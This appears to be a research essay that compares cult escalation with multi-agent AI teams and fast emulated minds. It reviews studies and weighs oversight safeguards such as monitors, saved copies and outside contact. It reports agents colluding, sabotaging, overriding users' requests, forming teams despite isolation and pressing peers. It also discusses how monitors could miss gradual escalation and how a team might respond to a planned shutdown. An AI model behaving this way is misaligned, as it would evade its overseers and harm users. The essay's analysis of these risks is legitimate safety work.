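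The church's website claimed 1,061 adherents, but *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller following. In its data, which ran to 5 February, the church's forum had 51 subscribers and 153 posts, on a site with more than 27,000 active agents.

Humans could post on Moltbook, although Wang and colleagues treat Crustafarianism as a shared delusion that grew because no human was there to correct it. The site's database was unsecured, and people could post as any agent. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) describes security research which found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed.

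Ning Li also looked for human involvement in the timing of posts. The agents' software activated them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, so an autonomous agent should post fairly regularly, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Li treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1 as a sign of human prompting. The account that founded Crustafarianism scored above 2. Li also traced six viral themes, including claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity. None began with a clearly autonomous account, though two of the six accounts that started them had posted too little to classify.

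Irregular timing suggests but does not prove that a person wrote the posts, since the founder of a popular movement might post in bursts for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues also found evidence of human involvement. Activity on the site followed North American and European business hours, although agents don't sleep, and 13.7 percent of agents showed signs of coordination. Crustafarianism is therefore poor evidence that agents left to themselves will invent a religion.

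Another of Wang and colleagues' examples looks even weaker. They describe an account called WinWard that called for AI autonomy and drew enthusiastic agreement, which they present as agents reinforcing one another's bias. Li identifies WinWard as one of four accounts that together wrote 32 percent of all comments in the data. The median gap between these accounts' comments on the same post was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, so the apparent radicalisation among agents may have been one person's campaign.

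### Agents that talked past one another

Norms can't escalate unless members influence one another, and Moltbook's agents seem to have had little influence on each other. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used votes to test whether agents learned from approval. If they did, each agent's posts should have moved towards the content of its earlier popular posts and away from its unpopular ones. The posts moved no more in that direction than they appeared to when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post also had almost no effect on what an agent wrote next, and no account stayed influential for long.

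Zhang and colleagues also found that conversations were shallow. Only 4.1 percent of interacting pairs replied to each other, and almost nine in ten comments answered the original post instead of another comment. Crustafarianism had scriptures and declarations of faith, but a high-demand group also needs members who notice and care about what the others do. An agent that announced its conversion gave up no money, home or family, so it had almost nothing to lose by leaving.

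Agents may still be able to influence one another under other conditions. Moltbook agents ran every few hours and read a changing feed, and Li and colleagues attribute the lack of consensus to the absence of a shared memory. Their method would also detect a change of subject more easily than a change in what an agent considers acceptable. Brach and colleagues mention other research in which agents shifted towards content that won votes. Members of a small team with a common task and a shared memory would have far more reason to respond to one another.

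### A hidden coordinator in a communal home

Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, studied groups of five agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, that played residents of a communal home. Over 15 turns, an automated management system demanded political statements, intimate disclosures and punishments, and finally told the residents to choose one of them to send out into the freezing cold. The demands became more extreme, but this was not norm escalation in the strict sense, because the system issued each demand regardless of how the agents had responded to the previous one.

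Some groups had an acknowledged leader. In others, one agent secretly edited the discussion and sent the results to the rest as updates to "team policy". A third set had no leader. Agents could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write a private monologue. Fukui, a psychiatrist, measured "dissociation" with an index:

z(share of actions spent on monologue) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words)

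Here z is the number of standard deviations a group's figure is above or below the average. The table gives results for groups with detailed ethical instructions, with 25 runs per structure.

| Structure | Average dissociation index |
|---|---|
| Hidden coordinator | 0.65 |
| No leader | −0.08 |
| Visible leader | −0.34 |

The hidden coordinator raised the index by almost one standard deviation compared with a visible leader (g = 0.975). The difference between a visible leader and no leader was small enough to be due to chance.

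The index is a questionable measure of anything like dissociation. Fukui told the hidden coordinator that the others could not directly see its statements, so it had an obvious reason to write privately. Monologue made up 44 percent of its actions, compared with 22 percent for a visible leader, and counted towards the group's score. If all five agents acted about equally often, this one agent accounts for roughly half of the difference in monologue between the two kinds of group.

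The other four agents also wrote more monologue under a hidden coordinator than under a visible leader (11 percent of actions compared with 5 percent), even though they did not know that the coordinator existed. But the agents under the hidden coordinator received anonymous policy updates, while the other groups received summaries from a named leader, and the unexplained announcements may themselves have changed the agents' behaviour. Word counts also can't show whether an agent was withdrawn, cautious or just playing its part. Fukui had not systematically checked the word lists against human judgement, and tested only one model in the communal home.

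In a separate task, 125 groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every group found at least one error, whatever its leadership. Fukui takes this as a warning that tests of output can miss internal distortion. An equally good explanation is that the distortion, if it existed, had no practical effect on such an easy task.

The experiment provides little evidence about charisma, because the visible leader had a title and the right to summarise discussions, but no healings, prophecies or years of devotion to draw on. The pressure also didn't always work. In one run that Fukui quotes, the visible leader wrote afterwards that "we all said no, together". Those agents had instructions not to give in to group pressure, and united resistance is as familiar from fiction as submission is, so even their refusal could be imitation.

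Fukui also summarises earlier simulations in which hidden censorship produced more "collective pathology" than censorship the agents could see. If that is right, secret filtering of news may do more harm than open filtering. Jonestown's residents knew that Jones supplied their news. Fukui's two findings come from the same research programme and rely on similar measures, so the second adds little independent support to the first.

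### Agents that hide their assigned opinions

The enforced-norms model depends on what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which members privately reject a rule but believe that the others accept it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (Yashwanth YS, 2026) looked for it in eight language models, using 100 scenarios such as an order to return to the office. In each group of 20 agents, 16 had instructions that gave them a private objection to the policy and told them to fit in. The other four supported the policy.

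After a discussion, a new message voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. YS counted a "cascade" if open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. The table shows five of the eight models. The third column gives the result when YS removed both the instruction to fit in and the statement that others seemed supportive.

| Model | Objectors who conformed | Conformed without those prompts | Scenarios with a cascade |
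|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.2% | 53.3% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 86.9% | 66.1% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5% | 70.1% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 52.4% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 93.7% | 91.6% | 0% |

YS concludes that conformity arises from the interaction, not the instructions. The third column only partly supports this. For Llama, the two prompts accounted for about 40 percentage points. Even without them, the instructions still labelled the agent's objection "YOUR PRIVATE BELIEF", which a model could reasonably interpret as a hint to keep it private. Neutral remarks also counted as conforming, so an agent that politely avoided taking sides was scored the same as one that praised the policy.

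The agents' guesses about one another are better evidence. After the discussion, YS asked objectors running on three models to estimate how many of the group privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80 percent, but the average guess was 66 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 49 percent for GPT-4o and 42 percent for Kimi. Models that conformed more also underestimated opposition more, as the theory predicts, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

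The agents differed from people in one respect. Research on humans that YS cites found that revealing what others privately think can quickly change behaviour. With GPT-4o, a dissenter who reported an anonymous poll showing that 80 percent opposed the policy set off cascades in only 25 percent of scenarios, compared with 64 percent when the dissenter instead mentioned private talks with several people who agreed. If false beliefs about the majority were all that kept the agents quiet, the poll should have worked better. Kimi's agents did not cascade in either case.

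The agents' silence is a weak parallel to Christine Miller's lone objection at Jonestown, because the agents had nothing to lose by speaking. YS also did not measure whether the agents punished dissenters, which is the step that keeps a rejected norm going in the model. The experiment shows that agents can hide an opinion they have been given, but not whether they would enforce a rule against one another to look sincere.

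### How discussion builds a norm

Muralidharan and colleagues came closer to isolating a mechanism by testing agents with and without particular features of group life. Twelve agents played a game for 20 rounds in groups of four. Each agent received 10 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four members. Each token contributed therefore earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the giver, so a selfish player would give nothing.

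In some conditions the agents talked before deciding. In others they rated one another, and agents with low ratings were less likely to join good groups and could lose their place. The researchers also asked agents privately what others usually gave and what they ought to give.

Asking these questions raised average contributions in all four models by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens. The agents saw their own answers in later rounds, so the questions changed the behaviour they were meant to measure. An interviewer who repeatedly asks members of a closed group what is normal there could also change their behaviour.

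Discussion did more than the ratings to make low contributors conform. Over the rounds, counterproposals became rarer, agreement became almost universal, and more agents recommended keeping contributions unchanged. Fewer than 1 percent of agents were expelled, so the norm formed mainly through discussion and adjustment rather than through the removal of low contributors.

The agents behaved differently when the researchers removed discussion, which is better evidence of a mechanism than a resemblance to a cult would be. However, the four models were small, and the norm was harmless and settled at a stable level. The game did not reward agents for demanding more than the last speaker, so it could not show whether they would escalate.

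### When GPT-4o changes its mind

Self-justification can occur in a single agent. Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues reported in 2025 that after GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, its opinion of him shifted towards the essay's position. The shift was larger when the instructions made the choice of essay seem free, as dissonance theory predicts.

However, the large 2024 replication with human students found no detectable effect of free choice. GPT-4o thus matched the textbook account more closely than the human students did, as one would expect if it had learned the pattern from psychology books. A simpler explanation for the basic shift in opinion is that a language model continues the text it is given, so an essay praising someone makes further praise more likely. Removing the essay from the conversation before asking for an opinion would test this. If the shift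 disappeared, the model would have been staying consistent with the text rather than defending its choice.

### Teams with work to do

Most of these agents were playing roles. Teams with practical tasks have less reason to follow a story about cults, and they fail less dramatically. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users everyday tasks that required sharing something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, results were worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

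In the budget task, a designated leader and clear priorities improved the results. This fits Fukui's finding that a visible leader did no measurable harm, and it balances the disaster cases, where leadership appears only as a danger. Requiring agents to read their messages before placing an order helped with the food orders. But better coordination doesn't necessarily make a group safer, because a leader who helps a team share a budget could also help it carry out a harmful plan.

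Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and coordination failures in groups of Claude agents. Anthropic warns that quirks that are harmless in individual agents might combine to produce unwanted results in a group. If so, testing each agent alone would not be enough to show that a group is safe, and a group could go wrong without a leader or a doctrine.

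*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a shared database and several layers of safety controls. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so the agents could not make a false step valid by agreeing on it. But the finished proof doesn't show how the agents treated one another or their instructions, since members of a team could learn to hide their mistakes and still produce correct mathematics.

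## Which conditions a secluded team of fast minds would share

Martin and colleagues report that the 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked for 28.7 hours without internet access or a researcher to direct them. They were a real secluded team, though a short-lived one. Most writing about teams of fast minds concerns emulated people, whom nobody has observed. Claims about how they would behave are therefore inferred from human groups, and some are little better than guesses.

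### Emulated people, enhanced people and AI agents

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the most detailed picture of such teams. Hanson uses standard economics and social science to work out how emulated people, or "ems", would live. The typical em thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human. Employers often copy whole teams, whose members start work together, retire together, socialise mostly with one another and almost never split up. Newly copied teams soon develop their own cultures. These teams already resemble closed groups, even though Hanson is describing an ordinary workplace.

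In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A copy could do an hour's work at its peak and then accept deletion, because a fresh copy would take over. Peoples Temple took years to get members to declare themselves willing to die, whereas employers of emulations could select for that willingness from the start. However, a copy might not regard deletion as death. Hanson expects emulations to think of it as a part of their lives they choose not to remember.

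Anna Salamon hopes that speed could make AI development safer. In a talk based on joint work with Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, she imagines a developer four years ahead of its rivals. If it ran emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. Such emulation may be far off. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites a workshop that judged it potentially the most useful contribution of neuroscience to AI safety, but the least feasible.

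People with enhanced brains would be smarter but not much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes minds that think faster from minds that think better and from large groups of ordinary minds. Enhanced people would still sleep at night and talk at roughly the usual pace, so they would experience about as much time between weekly inspections as anyone else. The doctors and scientists in Aum are the best comparison for a team of such people.

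AI agents write quickly but also wait for tools and for one another, so no single speed-up factor describes them. A thousand agents working in parallel for a day do a lot of work, but they have only one day of shared history. Norm escalation therefore probably depends more on how quickly agents reply to one another than on how many there are.

Forum discussions of uploaded people often concern the values they start with or the power they gain. *3. Uploading* argues that even very moral people could become autocrats if they had superhuman abilities. A participant in *A world of competing human emulations* worries that a perfect copy of a dangerous person would be just as dangerous. Neither problem requires a group. Value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about, is closer to norm escalation. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an advocate of amplifying human intelligence acknowledges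 that value drift is a problem but expects amplification to reduce the risk from AI overall.

### Five years in under two days

Peoples Temple took about five years, or 1,826 days, to get from its crisis of 1973 to the deaths at Jonestown. At 1,000 times human speed, a team would live through the same amount of subjective time in

1,826 / 1,000 ≈ 1.8 days

Outside events would seem correspondingly slow.

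| Outside event | Calendar time | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone answers a message | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| The next day's news arrives | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| Reviewers make their weekly visit | 1 week | 19 years |
| A court decides a case | 1 year | 1,000 years |

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered a much higher speed: an emulation running a million times as fast as a human would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (quoted in Milan, 2024, *On the potential of superfast minds*).

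These figures measure only how much time a team would have, so they don't predict what it would do. The slow starts of Peoples Temple and Heaven's Gate suggest that nineteen years without a visit need not end badly. The calculation also assumes that whatever drives escalation speeds up along with the minds.

Hanson makes a similar point about culture in a blog post, *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*. He sees no reason to expect digital minds to drift at a very different natural rate, after adjusting for their faster pace of life, but that pace means they would drift a given distance sooner. He thinks humans should accept such changes, and warns that strict control could amount to slavery. His argument is reasonable for changes in taste, religion or politics, but much less persuasive for a team that has come to regard killing as acceptable.

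### Built in, optional or absent

The table's classifications are inferences. A "built in" condition follows from the team being fast and secluded, and an "optional" one depends on how someone sets up the team.

| Condition | Emulated people | Enhanced people | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, scarce news from people outside | Built in | Optional | Built in |
| No way to leave | Optional | Optional | Usually built in |
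| Shared work and secrecy | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Dominant leader | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Punishments and rehearsals | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Exhaustion | Optional | Optional | Absent |
| Giving up property and family | Optional | Optional | Absent |
| Frequent clashes with ordinary humans | Absent | Optional | Absent |

A fast team could carry an enormous library, but it would still wait a long time for replies from outsiders. Suppose a member doubts a new rule and writes to a friend outside. The friend answers within an hour, but the member has waited six subjective weeks, surrounded by colleagues who could answer at once. By then the rule may seem normal, although no leader has censored anything. An outside contact who ran at the same speed would remove the delay.

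An emulated person might be unable to leave unless someone outside provided a computer to run them on. This barrier would prevent selective exit but trap dissenters in the group.

Copying can have the same effect as selective exit. If a team has ten members with commitment levels from 1 to 10, and a manager replaces members 1, 2 and 3 with copies of members 8, 9 and 10, the average rises from 5.5 to 7.6, though nobody has changed their mind. The manager might only have been choosing the hardest workers. Hanson (1994) warned in *If Uploads Come First* that fast, cheap copying could once again make evolution a powerful influence on human values.

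Whoever controls the saved copies could also replace a doubting member with a version from the week before. Jones and Asahara had nothing comparable. Shulman proposes regular resets as a way to prevent "ideological drift", but resets would preserve a bad ideology just as well.

Shared work and secrecy raise commitment even when no one plans to exploit them. The writer Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups in and around the rationalist community for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Staff at one group, Leverage Research, lived together and relied on the organisation for meals, transport and help in mental health crises, and some found themselves helpless when they left. Its research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups could not check the others, and the unhealthy ones began to suspect sabotage. A secluded team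 would start with many of these arrangements, and its owners might regard them as ordinary security.

A secluded team of fast minds need not have a dominant leader, but speed would make one more powerful. Hanson thinks strong rulers would be more feasible among ems, partly because leaders could run faster than their followers. He expects em speeds to cluster at levels, each about eight times as fast as the one below. A leader one level above the team would have about eight hours to prepare for every hour the others spent in a meeting. With that much time, and with copies to talk to each member separately, the leader could keep followers apart. In the Fermat team, by contrast, researchers assigned one agent to lead and 999 to help, and the lead had no charismatic authority to defend.

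Loyalty tests could accidentally become rehearsals for obeying harmful orders. Hanson expects ems (brain emulations) to agree to occasional simulations that they can't distinguish from reality. Anyone in an unusual situation would then suspect a test, which he thinks would make ems especially loyal. At the Jonestown rehearsal, Edith Roller suspected a trick, which may have made it easier for her to obey. If overseers constantly test a team, its members might carry out a real harmful order because they think it is another test.

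Whether the team would be exhausted depends on its employer. Hanson's ems might work 12 hours per subjective day, but an employer could start each task with a rested copy. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* discusses the possibility that an emulated brain needs body-like input just to remain stable. If so, a bare virtual room could harm its occupants even if nobody meant to punish them.

AI agents have no bodies to tire and no house or family to give up, so a group cannot build their commitment in those ways, but they can still ask one another for sacrifices. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate a July 2026 incident, writes in *the hugging face attack surprised me* that 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another formed large teams within days and often pressed their peers to risk failing their own tasks for the group. This is better evidence of social pressure than the religion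 on Moltbook, because the agents had a common goal and changed their behavior. It does not show that they would have accepted steadily worse demands, or that their motives resembled those of human followers.

A fast team would rarely encounter hostile humans in subjective time. Four outside events set off the major alerts at Jonestown in about 14 months. At that calendar rate, a team running 1,000 times as fast as humans would face one roughly every 300 subjective years, while internal causes would speed up with the team. If external causes drive most escalation, speed should make a team safer per subjective year.

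But each outside threat would also last longer in the team's subjective time. Asahara expected a police raid, so he ordered the subway attack, and Aum carried it out two days later. A fast team that learned of a planned shutdown two days in advance would have more than five subjective years to think about it. The team could also imagine enemies at any time, as Heaven's Gate did, or come into conflict with another fast team.

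### Chosen for a task, watched and probably peaceful

One argument against the comparison is that employers would choose fast minds for their competence, whereas the members of Peoples Temple were looking for justice or salvation. Aum partly answers this, since scientific training did not stop its chemists and doctors from helping to kill, although they had joined a religion first. Leverage Research is a closer match because it was a research organisation, and Brennan's interviewees insisted that no single wrongdoer had caused its problems. However, the interviewees were a small, close-knit group, and Brennan knew some of them personally.

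Brennan also found support for the objection. Groups with practical goals, such as the team at Leverage that was launching a cryptocurrency, worked better than groups that spent their days analysing members' minds. An outside test of success gives people a way to judge their work besides the group's approval. The Fermat team had an excellent test, because a computer checked its proof. Salamon's emulated researchers would have a poorer one, since they might work for centuries on safety measures that nobody could fully test until someone built the dangerous system.

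The comparison may also treat artificial minds as too human. A review on Econlib (2016) criticizes Hanson's analysis for tacitly assuming that ems are as human as we are. The same assumption is a serious problem for any argument from Jonestown to AI agents. It matters less for a faithful emulation, which would probably copy a person's readiness to obey and to justify past choices along with their skills. Bostrom lists inherited human values as one reason emulations might be safer than other AI, but the human values of Peoples Temple members did not prevent the deaths at Jonestown.

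Overseers could record, pause or restore a team, which nobody could do at Jonestown. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes. At that rate, nineteen years would produce about two million copies of each member. If a member's values had changed in one direction only, a reviewer could test the middle copy, discard the half in which no change occurred, and repeat. About 21 tests would find when the change happened. This is an advantage over any human case, but the reviewer would first need a reason to look, and then a reliable test.

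People could not find that reason by reading everything. An earlier project produced roughly six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write, and the Fermat team wrote a third as much. That is about 1.5 billion words, which would take one person 50 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. Anthropic points out that existing institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough.

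In the Fermat experiment, a classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a second automated monitor reviewed the team's actions. Such monitors can keep up with the team, but one built from the same model as the team might share the team's blind spots. A monitor could also miss escalation if it compared each action with the previous day's practice, because each step might be small. Comparing current practice with the first day's rules would work better.

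The strongest objection is that most isolated groups never kill anyone, and speed alone is no reason to expect fast teams to be worse. This is less reassuring if the teams are copies of one another, because they could all fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has a 1 percent chance of going badly wrong. Among 100 unrelated teams, about one would fail, and the others might notice. If the 100 teams were identical copies in identical conditions, there would be a 99 percent chance that none failed and a 1 percent chance that all of them did. Real copies would diverge as their experiences differed, so the true risk would lie between these extremes.

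### Safeguards and the evidence for them

No one has tested any safeguard on a secluded team of fast minds, so the support for each comes from other settings.

The evidence for rotating leaders is moderate and comes mainly from the study of banks' bad loans and from peaceful religious orders with fixed terms. Rotation also keeps the benefits of leadership that Paliskara and colleagues observed when agents shared a budget. But the new leader must not be a copy of the old one, because a copy might feel the same need to defend past decisions.

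Protecting dissent also has moderate support, mainly from Milgram's finding that obedience fell sharply when two other people refused. A single early refuser had a weaker effect, which suggests protecting several dissenters instead of appointing one official critic. Brennan writes that when someone objected, the leader of another group, Black Lotus, consulted several followers and sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector, even if most of them thought the leader was wrong. Dissenters therefore need to be able to find one another without going through the leader.

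Saved copies offer a form of dissent that no human group has had. Overseers could run a copy of a member saved on the first day, describe the team's current practices and ask what it thinks. That copy would not have taken the small steps that led to those practices, and its colleagues would find it hard to dismiss it as an ignorant outsider. The idea is speculative, and a copy that agreed to everything would prove little if the original had been obedient from the start.

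There is good evidence, mainly from Barker's fieldwork, that private contact with outsiders can reveal hidden doubts. Whether it prevents violence is less certain, because members of Heaven's Gate also had outside contact. The contact probably has to be confidential and cover life inside the group. Brennan advises checking the group's claims with someone whom nobody in the group introduced.

Secrecy need not rule this out. In one of Hanson's proposals, a copy examines confidential material inside a sealed system that releases only a one-bit answer, such as yes or no. Shulman suggests inspection by joint teams of copies from rival lineages, each able to raise the alarm independently. Inspectors from different lineages would also be less likely to all have the same blind spot.

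A real exit protects the person who leaves, but only weak evidence suggests that it makes the remaining group less extreme. Heaven's Gate, for instance, made leaving easier than the peaceful Hutterites do. An emulated person who left would need a computer to run on and people to live among. Hanson thinks a slow retirement would be very cheap, but someone who moved to human speed for a week would miss 19 years of their former colleagues' lives. An AI agent would at least need a way to stop work and report why. Overseers should record these reports before restarting the agent so that the restart doesn't erase the warning.

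Evidence that escalation can start from internal causes, without outside pressure, supports timing reviews by the team's subjective time. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year passes in about nine hours, so a yearly review would have to happen that often. Frequent visits are not enough, though. Tokyo officials inspected Aum twice around the time of its first murder and still granted it legal recognition. Inspectors also need private interviews and access to records that the leaders do not control.

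Reviewers also need time to understand what they find, so the team would have to stop during the review. A subjective month takes about 44 minutes at this speed. If the team stopped for a one-hour review after each subjective month, it would run only 42 percent of the time but still work about 420 times as fast as humans.
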